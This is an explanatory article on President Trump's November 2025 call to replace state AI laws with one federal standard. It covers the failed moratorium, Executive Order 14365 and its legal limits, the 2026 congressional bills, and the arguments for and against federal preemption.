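# Trump's call for one federal AI standard instead of a "patchwork" of 50 state regimes

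## The November 2025 post and what followed it

On 18 November 2025 President Donald Trump called on Congress to replace the states' separate laws on artificial intelligence with one federal standard. The United States had no general federal law on AI, only a few narrow measures such as the Take It Down Act of May 2025 against deepfake exploitation, and state legislatures had been filling the gap. Trump complained that this left companies facing "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Congress did not act on his call that year or the next. Three weeks after making it, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law. By December 2026 the main AI bills before Congress would all have left stronger state laws in force if passed.

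### Preemption and the vote of July 2025

Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme where the two conflict, and Congress can go further and bar states from regulating a subject at all. Depending on its wording, a federal statute can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Either way, preemption requires an enacted law, meaning one that Congress has passed and the president has signed. A bill is a proposal before a legislature and has no legal force, and most bills never become law.

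In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress had already tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing AI laws, without federal rules to replace them. They attached it to the budget bill, but the Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions that don't affect spending or revenue from such bills. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), the federal fund for extending internet access. The bill would have made $500 million available under BEAD for AI development and excluded states that regulated AI companies heavily. *Scalise* (Neenan, 2025) reports Democrats' claim that the text would also have let the Commerce Department claw back part of the programme's existing $42.45 billion.

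In July the Senate struck the provision 99 to 1. The tally somewhat exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had pushed the moratorium, also voted to strike it. Axios reported in *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* that by November Cruz had promised to revive the effort, despite resistance from fellow Republicans such as Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee.

### Two posts on one day

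Reports of Trump's call quote two different texts, probably because he posted twice. Computerworld's *Trump calls for federal AI standard, warns China will 'easily catch' US* refers to "two posts" on Truth Social, Trump's social network, and the timing fits. A repost of the shorter text, Trump's *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post* (2025), is timestamped 4:56 p.m. Washington time. Less than two hours later, MLex's *US President Trump calls for 'one Federal Standard' for AI regulation* (2025) summarised a text that mentioned the yearly defence bill, which the 4:56 post does not mention.

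Both share most of their wording. Trump wrote that investment in AI was making the American economy the "HOTTEST" in the world, and that "overregulation by the States" threatened to undermine this "Growth Engine". He claimed that some states were trying to embed "DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion) in AI models, producing "Woke AI". His parenthetical mention of a "Black George Washington" alluded to pictures that Google's Gemini had generated in early 2024. His central demand was that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes".

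The two posts differ after that sentence. The 4:56 post ends with an assurance that the country could do this in a way that "protects children AND prevents censorship". The later post refers to the engine as a "Major Growth Engine", as Fox News quoted it, and replaces the mention of children with a warning that without one standard, China "will easily catch us in the AI race". Trump also told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill", as Quartz and others quoted him. The NDAA is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, and lawmakers like to attach unrelated measures to it because it nearly always passes.

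Some of the confusion comes from reports that blended the two posts. Insurance Journal's *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) attributes both the earlier post's "Growth Engine" phrase and the later post's reference to the defence bill to "a post". The White House used the later version when it quoted Trump in December. The posts' only detail about what the federal standard would contain was the earlier one's assurance about children and censorship.

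### The defence bill

Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, had said the day before that Republican leaders were considering a preemption measure for the NDAA. It is unclear exactly what they had in mind. Bloomberg (2025), citing people familiar with the talks, reported that one version would have exempted AI companies from state laws for up to five years if they agreed to federal standards on transparency and child safety. But Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* described the failed proposal as one to override most state AI laws with no new federal framework. Only the version Bloomberg reported resembles the "Federal Standard" in the post.

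Meanwhile, the White House was preparing another route. A draft executive order that leaked in November proposed a task force to sue states and threatened their broadband funding. Trump did not sign it while the defence bill was still an option.

Scalise conceded to reporters on 2 December that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, though he said Republicans were "still looking at other places" (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025). Negotiators released the bill's final text without the provision on 7 December. The House passed the bill by 312 to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20 (Senate Republican Leader, 2025), and Trump signed it on 18 December (Trump, *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2025).

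By then Trump had announced, on the morning after the text came out, that he would sign a "ONE RULE Executive Order" that week. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says He’ll Sign Executive Order Curbing State AI Rules* (2025) quotes his argument that no company could get "50 Approvals every time they want to do something". The capitalised "ONE" comes from this December post; the November posts capitalised "MUST". The December post was also harsher about the states, "many of them bad actors", according to MLex's *Trump says 'one rule' AI order targeting states is imminent* (2025). Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025) pointed out that the post left open whether the order would set any national standard on matters like training data, discrimination or safety.

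Trump signed the order on 11 December and told reporters in the Oval Office that "there's only going to be one winner" in the race among nations, as Cooper reported in *Why President Trump signed an executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025).

### What Executive Order 14365 does

An executive order cannot preempt state and local AI laws on its own, although StateScoop had described the coming order as one that would. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. To override a state law, the federal government needs a statute or a regulation that an agency has issued under powers Congress gave it. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025), Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI notes that the order does not purport to preempt anything. Bullock interprets it as a way to make preemption easier later and to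 make regulating costlier for states in the meantime.

The text in the Federal Register (2025) has nine short sections. Section 1 gives the reasons, and Section 2 states the policy in one sentence, which is to pursue AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". Section 1 singles out one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". The leaked draft had also criticized SB 53, California's transparency law for developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as speculation. Neither passage is in the signed version. Bullock thought their removal made a federal attack on SB 53 "merely probable" rather than near certain.

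**Section 3** gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order suggests two main grounds. One is that existing federal regulations already preempt a state law, which is a weak argument while there is so little federal AI regulation. The other is the dormant commerce clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this some limit on state laws that obstruct that trade.

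Bullock doubts that this second argument would work against the best-known state laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that such laws generally stand unless they purposely discriminate against out-of-state businesses, and even advocates of preemption mostly accept that the AI laws do not. Those advocates prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court can strike down a law whose burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits. To use *Pike* against an AI safety law, a judge would have to decide that the law's safety benefits are small, which is the kind of policy judgement the Court in *Ross* left to legislatures. Bullock allows that some other state law, such as one that favoured local developers, could well be struck down.

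Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws, naming those that are "onerous" and conflict with the order's policy. At a minimum, the evaluation had to name laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

Bullock thinks Section 5, which covers federal funding, is the part most likely to change what states do. States with laws on the Commerce list are to lose their remaining BEAD funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". After the administration cut the programme's cost, states and territories stood to have about $21 billion left once they had paid to build networks. Agencies must also consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants, including a binding promise from a state not to enforce its AI law while the grant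 runs. These grants make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion that the federal government gives state and local governments each year.

Bullock says nobody knows whether the administration can lawfully withhold the BEAD broadband money. Congress set the formula for distributing it and did not mention AI. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled against the Department of Transportation in a comparable case, where the department had made its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. States suing over BEAD would have a harder time, though. The statute exempts BEAD decisions from the usual ban on arbitrary agency action, and in suits brought under the statute, courts can overturn those decisions only for something like corruption, fraud or misconduct. Bullock adds that years of delay might be enough to deter a state anyway. Poorer rural states would feel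 more pressure than California or New York because they need the money more.

**Section 6** directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This looks like the weakest part legally, because the FCC's statute covers telecommunications and AI is not a telecommunications service. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter of preemption whom Bullock cites, called the attempt to stretch the statute to cover AI "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

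Section 7 gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The target was evidently Colorado's law, but that law covers only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, so it could require a false output only if some other valid law already did. Bullock calls the Colorado statute "a pretty bad law" but expected states to win if the matter went to court.

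Under section 8, two White House advisers were to draft a legislative recommendation to Congress for a federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. The recommendation must not propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data centre infrastructure (except general permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The order leaves room for other exemptions. These exemptions apply only to the recommendation, and nothing in sections 3 or 5 stops the task force from suing over a child safety law or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. Under section 9, nobody can enforce the order against the government.

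The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet from the day of the signing, presents all this as protection from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime". However, only Congress or the doubtful FCC proceeding could produce rules to replace the state ones.

### Missed deadlines and a short framework

The Commerce list determines which states lose broadband money, and the FCC's 90 days start only when it is published. It was due on 11 March 2026, as were the BEAD conditions and the FTC statement. On 24 April Axios reported in *Trump's missed AI deadlines* that the agencies had not completed or announced any of the three. An FTC spokesman promised the statement "very soon", and Commerce did not reply. Some websites give 11 March as the list's publication date, which seems to be a confusion with its deadline.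 It is uncertain whether Commerce has published the list since April.

In April, companies and state legislators were also still waiting to learn which laws the task force would target. Meanwhile, White House staff were calling legislators in Republican states to get AI bills changed.

The White House released the legislative recommendation on 20 March. The *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens with the protection of children and the powers of parents, the theme that had dropped out of Trump's second post. Axios judged the four-page document more a list of priorities than a plan, and Congress would have to write the law.

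Colorado repealed its AI law before the order's theories could be tested against it. The administration's July proposal against state AI laws it considered ideological named the Colorado law, which the state had already repealed, as Sequeira reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). Federal pressure may have contributed to the repeal, but the law had powerful critics in Colorado well before the order. Governor Jared Polis, the Democrat who had signed it, supported broad federal preemption to get rid of it.

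Other states kept working on AI legislation. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that six months after the order, legislators had retreated from sweeping bills like Colorado's and were returning with narrower ones on chatbots and children, employers' use of AI, and preventing catastrophes.

### Congress in 2026

Some of the moratorium's opponents adopted the language of a single standard for their own ends. By April, Blackburn, who had resisted Cruz's effort, was promoting the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, 2026) begins its case for the bill with the complaint that technology companies, unlike makers of aircraft or coffee pots, owe their users no duty of care.

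On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most developed attempt at a bargain, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. According to LawAI, Trahan agreed after news of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cyberattacks.

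Their draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but only for three years. States could still have regulated how people and businesses use AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the preempted laws would have included a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking. The office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", though the bill does not distinguish that from preemption.

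In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish their methods for handling catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the federal rules. This proposal came closer than any other since the November post to replacing state rules with a federal standard. Safety groups immediately attacked the preemption clause.

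On 23 July the same sponsors introduced part of the framework as the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as a national, risk-based framework. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had come to a vote of the full House.

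In November 2026 the Democrats won the midterm elections, and they will hold both chambers from January 2027. The bills now attracting attention look very different from the moratorium. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious ones as of 4 December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House. Each would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's would require approval before any advanced model's release. The SAFE draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not take effect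 for 18 months.

None of the three would preempt stronger state laws. They would create a federal floor, so a company could face both a national standard and additional state requirements, whereas Trump asked for a single standard. Obernolte, who had wanted preemption most, has not formally signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress, with Trump still in office to sign or veto what it passes. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the new majorities could produce a federal standard but will not end the patchwork.

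## The case for one federal standard

AI companies generally sell the same model in every state, so supporters of preemption argue that Congress should write the rules for it. In *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong*, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, compares AI to air travel, where nobody wants the rules for a plane to change with each state it flies over. Ted Cruz, who calls himself "a ferocious believer in federalism", told a Politico conference in September 2025 that Congress should set the rules for interstate commerce, because "contradictory rules" from the states would make compliance "unworkable", MeriTalk reported.

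Each extra set of rules, even a mild one, costs a company money because someone has to read the law, work out whether it applies and file any reports. Large companies can absorb this more easily than start-ups. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told senators that differing state laws therefore give "more power" to big technology companies, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). The American Innovators Network, a start-up lobby, went further in June 2025 and called compliance "a complete barrier to entry", in a statement reprinted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The broadest state law, Colorado's, had not yet taken effect at the time.

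David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a more careful version of the argument. According to MeriTalk, he said that SB 53, California's transparency law, was not bad by itself, but he objected to start-ups having to keep up with separate reports and deadlines in every state. SB 53 is an odd example of that burden, though, because its reporting duties fall on large developers.

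Supporters also worry that one strict state could set AI rules for the whole country. A company that can't build a separate model for each state may build every model to the most demanding state's rules, and people elsewhere have no vote in that state. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in September 2025 that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation" (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). Trump had made much the same point in July, when News From The States quoted him as saying, "You can't have three or four states holding you up." Sacks made a version of this argument to Republicans who wanted their own states to outlaw bias against conservatives. In a December post that MRC Free Speech America (2025) quotes, he wrote that such laws would achieve little, while "Blue States like California have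 the most market power".

This argument is in tension with the one about 50 regimes. If companies build everything to California's standard, they face one demanding set of rules rather than fifty. Both problems could still exist at once if the strictest state determined how companies design a model and every state required its own paperwork.

Supporters think Congress is also better placed to judge the stakes because it, unlike a state legislature, has to consider national security and foreign competition. Congress has passed very little on AI, but Castro argues that this is partly because of state laws. Castro's reasoning is that advocates of regulation have no incentive to compromise in Washington as long as they can take their bill to whichever legislature likes it most, and that preemption would force them to. But preemption would also weaken companies' incentive to compromise, since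 a company already free of state rules has less reason to accept federal ones.

### Where the post's wording came from

"Patchwork" was a common word in this debate well before Trump used it in a post. Tech Policy Press traces the idea of a moratorium to Thierer, who in May 2024 proposed a "learning period" to hold off new federal mandates and a "looming patchwork" of state ones. He modeled it on a 1998 law on internet taxes.

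In OpenAI's advice to the White House on the coming AI Action Plan, dated 13 March 2025, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that "781 and counting" AI bills in the states made up a "patchwork of regulations" that "risks bogging down innovation". OpenAI asked for less than Trump later did. It proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would share information with the federal government and get relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress. Several other companies and trade groups also asked for a federal law, often citing the same tracker of state bills, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

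The closest match to Trump's wording comes from the campaign for Cruz's moratorium. In a June statement, the American Innovators Network complained of "a patchwork of state regulatory regimes", which is Trump's phrase without the number. Around the same time, Americans for Tax Reform wrote of "a patchwork of 50 state laws". Trump himself had already called for "a single federal standard, not 50 different states" when he launched the Action Plan on 23 July (Spokane Public Radio, 2025).

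Cruz also used similar wording that September. On the 10th he released a framework to "prevent a patchwork of burdensome AI regulation", in the words of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, and the following week he said "We need one clear federal standard". But at the hearing on the 10th he also quoted Trump as wanting to end the "patchwork", so the two men were borrowing the phrase from each other.

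Cruz did not say what the standard would contain. The bill he released with the framework, the SANDBOX Act, would let companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations. It would leave state laws alone, as the CHRO Association, a group for heads of human resources, pointed out to its members.

The best evidence of borrowing concerns the moratorium rather than the November post. Cruz also called his proposed ban a "learning period", an unusual name for a specific policy that Thierer had already published. Nothing as distinctive links the post to any one earlier text. "Regulatory regime" is ordinary policy language, and much of the technology lobby was already talking about a patchwork by then. OpenAI's submission included a notice letting the government reuse it without attribution, so the lack of a credit is weak evidence either way.

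Sacks is the most likely source for the post's pairing of two complaints, one about 50 separate state regimes and the other about "woke" AI. On the All-In podcast, which he co-hosts, he contrasted the European Union's attempt at a single AI authority with the American states: "We're gonna have 50. They're gonna have one." In the same episode, which All-In Predictions (2025) dates to 3 October, he warned of "the return of woke AI at the state level". Trump's post made both complaints six weeks later. This does not prove that Sacks was the source, because Cruz had attacked both contradictory state standards and Colorado's supposed diversity goals in September, and Trump had signed an order against ideological bias in the government's own AI systems in July.

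### Fifty regimes "by definition"

According to the first section of Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), state-by-state regulation "by definition creates a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". This version of the argument doesn't depend on what any state has done.

This is true in one sense. If fifty legislatures have power over a subject, there are fifty legal regimes, even if most of them have passed nothing or all of them have passed the same text. But the same is true of contract law, and the number of regimes doesn't determine how much a company must do differently in Ohio and in Texas. The order adds that the patchwork "makes compliance more challenging, particularly for start-ups", which doesn't follow from the definition. Sacks made the same kind of claim when he complained, in Bloomberg Government's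 *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025), of "50 different states running in 50 different directions". Whether these claims are right depends on which laws the states have passed, whom those laws cover and how much they differ.

Supporters often cite bills rather than enacted laws. The White House fact sheet on the order said legislatures had introduced "over 1,000 different AI bills, creating a patchwork of rules", but these were only proposals, like the 781 bills OpenAI cited. Oliver Roberts, a law lecturer, wrote more carefully in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) that companies "could be subject to 50 different AI safety standards".

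Pending state bills matter to a company that has to plan years ahead, and Congress is entitled to prevent a problem before it arrives. But an argument based on them depends on a forecast of what the states will do. The administration later narrowed its claim. In March 2026 it recommended that Congress preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update. Applying that test requires looking at particular laws.

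### The laws that supporters name

Castro would let states regulate how people use AI but not how developers build it. States make cyclists wear helmets, he writes, but they don't tell manufacturers how to design a bicycle. He would also keep general laws against discrimination and fraud, which apply whether a company makes decisions with "AI, Excel, or a dartboard". Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft made a similar distinction. Despite the talk of 50 conflicting rulebooks, Castro names only one state AI law, Colorado's, which covered both the developers of AI systems and the businesses using them.

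On 19 February 2026, two Republican members of the House, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who was supposed to be compiling the list of "onerous" state laws. They asked him to include two laws from their own states and one from New York City (Evans 2026).

They called the duties in Colorado's law vague, duplicative and technically infeasible, and cited a think tank's estimate that it could cost the state 40,000 jobs by 2030. They also quoted Governor Jared Polis as saying that a state-by-state patchwork "would leave consumers worse off overall". But Polis was asking for "a strong national policy governing AI consumer protection", whereas Trump's order promises a "minimally burdensome" one.

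Their second target was New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for AI developers that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. They objected to its audits, incident reports and liability provisions, and above all to its reach, since it would apply to any model "developed, deployed, or operated in whole or in part in New York state". A popular model would almost certainly meet that test wherever its developer was based, so one state could regulate for everyone. The letter is less reliable on the details of the act, because it quotes criticism from seven months before Hochul signed the act and takes the wording on reach from the Assembly bill.

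New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use AI in hiring to check their tools for "disparate impact", meaning worse results for some groups, even if unintended. The ordinance adds to the rules that a national employer has to follow, although as a city law it isn't one of Trump's "50 State Regulatory Regimes". Evans and Langworthy described all three laws as examples of "conflicting" regulation, but they did not identify any two requirements that a company could not meet at the same time.

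### Colorado's law and "Woke AI"

Colorado's law is also the main evidence for Trump's complaint about "Woke AI". The law, which Polis signed in May 2024, applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that play a part in major decisions about people in areas such as housing, hiring and health care. Developers and deployers had to guard against algorithmic discrimination and disclose how the systems were used.

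Sacks objected to the duty on developers. If a bank used a general-purpose model to help screen loan applicants and the results were worse for one ethnic group, the developer could be liable even if it knew nothing about the bank's decisions. Sacks thought developers could protect themselves only by building "a new DEI layer" into the model so that it avoided such outputs for everyone. Castro likewise expects developers to "over-correct for fear of complaints".

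The law did not require anyone to put an ideology into a model. As Bullock noted, it covered only unlawful discrimination. The worry that liability would make developers overcautious is reasonable, but it is a prediction about how companies would react. The administration's wording was also more tentative than Trump's. According to the order, the law "may even force" models to produce false results, and the White House fact sheet described Colorado and California as only "considering" such requirements.

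The law was also not yet in force when Trump posted. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but businesses and local governments complained about the cost, and Polis called a special session in August 2025 to revise it. Legislators could not agree on substantive changes and delayed the law to 30 June 2026. In 2026 they repealed the 2024 act and replaced it with narrower rules.

No state law explains "Black George Washington" either, because Gemini produced those pictures before Polis signed what Evans and Langworthy call the country's first comprehensive AI regulation. The pictures do show that a developer can over-correct badly. Sacks feared that states would turn the same mistake into a legal duty, whereas Trump's wording suggests that states were already responsible for it.

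### The race with China

In his second post, Trump presented a single standard as necessary to stay ahead of China. Rep. Gabe Evans was blunter and said the country could "regulate it into the hands of Communist China" (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter*, 2026).

OpenAI came closest to explaining how this would happen. Lehane wrote that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so they burden only the American side in the race. That is plausible, but it applies just as well to federal laws, so it is an argument for light rules whether the states or the federal government write them.

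None of these supporters cites a measurement of how much state laws have slowed American AI. Cruz instead says in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both* that the American and EU economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. He credits this partly to America's light regulation of the early internet and Europe's heavy regulation, and names shale oil and gas as the other main cause. His comparison is also about how strict the rules were rather than how many governments wrote them, and Sacks, in criticizing the states, said that even the EU had tried to bring its AI rules under one authority.

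The timing doesn't help the argument much. Lehane was already warning in March 2025 that America's lead was narrowing, and pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model. Colorado's law was not in force then, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act had passed. In the October podcast transcribed in Speak AI's *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*, Sacks judged the United States to be ahead of China in chips, data centres and closed models, and behind only in open-source models. He attributed the open-source gap to a determined Chinese push and weak American efforts. He mentioned a shortage of gas turbines as something that might hold data centres back. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the AI critic Gary Marcus accepted in 2026 that China was catching up but denied that too much American regulation was the reason.

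China also regulates AI nationally. Critics of the China argument say this shows that a country can have binding AI rules and still compete. Castro accepts that China has rules but thinks the important difference is that they don't conflict with one another. If he is right, China's example gives Congress a reason to write one set of rules, but not a reason to make them "minimally burdensome".

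## Who disputed the call, and why

Some opponents of Trump's call denied that differences among state laws were doing any harm. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, wrote that the complaint about these differences "rings hollow", because makers of cars, toys and drugs cope with local rules and AI companies already comply with stricter rules in Europe. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, saw "no evidence" that AI companies were unable to comply.

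Others accepted that the laws vary but did not think Congress should respond by overriding them. Writing for the National Taxpayers Union in *Three Issues with the Trump Administration’s Proposed Preemption of State AI Laws*, Nabil (2025) called the patchwork "increasingly complex and difficult for national developers to navigate", but still thought the administration's response went well beyond what the problem required.

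### Republicans and state officials

Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida objected on the day of Trump's post. According to Fox News, he called overriding state authority a "subsidy to Big Tech" that would stop states from protecting children from predatory apps. On 4 December he proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" for Florida. The Washington Examiner's *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal* reports that it includes a ban on AI therapy and more parental oversight of children's use of chatbots. Four days later, after Trump had promised an executive order, DeSantis wrote that Congress "hasn't proposed any coherent regulatory scheme" and wanted only a ten-year "AI amnesty", according to Raw Story's *National GOP reamed by Ron DeSantis over AI oversight*.

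Members of the Florida House disagreed with Governor DeSantis and thought AI policy was a federal matter, according to Florida Phoenix's *‘AI Week’ crashed by Trump-DeSantis battle over regulation* (2025). They later declined to hear his AI bill, and it failed.

Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had led 17 Republican governors against the moratorium earlier in 2025. In November she wrote, "Drop the preemption plan now and protect our kids and communities" (Nusca, 2025, *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation*). Her office had softened its tone by 2 December. Asked about the plan's return, it neither repeated nor withdrew her objection, but told Adams (2025, *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*) that she supported Trump's leadership on AI and wanted to "also protect Americans".

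Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri conceded on 3 December that there was probably "some crazy regulation out there" in the states. He thought federalism existed to allow for that, and said the states protecting children from deepfake pornography and traffickers were mostly Republican. The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025) quotes him and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who wanted states to keep the right to make laws on "AI and anything else for the benefit of their state". Her objection would apply even to a well-designed federal law that overrode state ones, whereas DeSantis mainly complained that Congress had no such law to offer.

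On 25 November, 36 attorneys general from 32 states, three territories and the District of Columbia wrote to Congress to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Two Republicans and two Democrats led the group. One of the four, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, said Congress "can't fail to create real safeguards and then block the states", according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025). JURIST's *Attorney generals warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported that the letter cited scams, chatbots that had inappropriate conversations with children, and "delusional generative AI outputs".

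State legislators sent their own letter that week. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, announced more than 290 signers, but the party breakdown in MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* adds up to 280, more than a third of them Republicans. After the preemption measure was dropped from the defence bill, ARI's president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, said Americans wanted safeguards, "not a rules-free zone for Big Tech" (MacKenzie, *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*).

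### No standard behind the standard

Many objectors thought Trump had misdescribed the choice. He contrasted one federal standard with 50 state ones, but no federal standard was on offer in late 2025, so the practical alternative to state law was almost no law. Gonzalez, Hester and other state legislators, together with Gary Marcus, had made this argument against the moratorium earlier that year in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*. They called it "a false choice" to compare state laws with a coherent federal law that did not exist.

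The argument also persuaded people who shared Trump's stated goal. *Statement on Republican Efforts to Block State AI Laws* (2025), from the centrist think tank Third Way, agreed that there must be one federal standard for developing AI and that Congress should end the patchwork of state laws on developers. But it objected to "bulldozing state protections without anything to replace them".

Trump's executive order gave the objectors some support, because it called for action against state laws before a national standard existed. The Floridian's *DeSantis Moves Forward with AI Protection Plans Despite Executive Order* quotes a passage saying that the administration must act against the most onerous state laws "until such a national standard exists."

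Supporters can reply to the charge that nobody in Washington was working on a standard by pointing to federal proposals from 2026, including the White House framework and the FRONTIER Act. However, none of these proposals existed when Trump posted, and none has become law. They also shifted the argument to what a federal standard should require. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the civil liberties group that Butler runs, called the March framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

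DeSantis repeated his original complaint in June, a week after Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. The Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026) quotes him as saying that preemption without "a sensible federal framework" was "just an amnesty for Big Tech". He was responding to reports that the White House was looking for another bill that could carry an override of state AI laws.

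Most supporters of the moratorium had said that Congress would write federal rules later. Bullock (2025) argues in *AI Federalism* that the federal rules should come first. He argues that once state laws are blocked, Congress has less reason to compromise, and nobody can learn from experience which state rules help and which are only a burden. Castro had argued the opposite, that state laws kept advocates of regulation from compromising. Bullock wants Congress to override only the kinds of state law that its own rules replace, unless it has deliberately decided that nobody should regulate a particular area.

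The FRONTIER Act came much closer to this than the moratorium had. As introduced, it would have barred new state duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It would have left alone state laws protecting minors and state rules for the businesses and people who use AI.

### What Congress did with earlier technologies

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, examines how Congress handled earlier technologies. It found that Congress usually overrode state law because conflicting rules were splitting up a national industry, one state was setting rules for everyone, or the subject needed federal expertise. Congress typically replaced the state rules with a federal one. Most of the cases below come from this study, with some details from Bullock.

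| Subject | What happened to state law | What Congress put in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic, 1958 | Federal rules replaced state rules on airspace | A federal aviation agency |
| Car emissions, 1965–67 | Congress overrode state limits but let California seek a waiver | National emissions standards |
| Nuclear power | States lost control of reactor construction, operation and radiation safety | Federal licensing and inspection |
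| Medical devices, 1976 | States could not set requirements that differed from federal ones | Regulation by the Food and Drug Administration |
| Airline fares and routes, 1978 | States could not regulate "rates, routes, or services" | Very little, because Congress cut federal rules too |
| Nutrition labels, 1990 | States could enforce the federal rules but not change them | Strict national labelling rules |
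| Genetically modified food, 2016 | Congress barred state labelling rules, including Vermont's | A much weaker national labelling rule |

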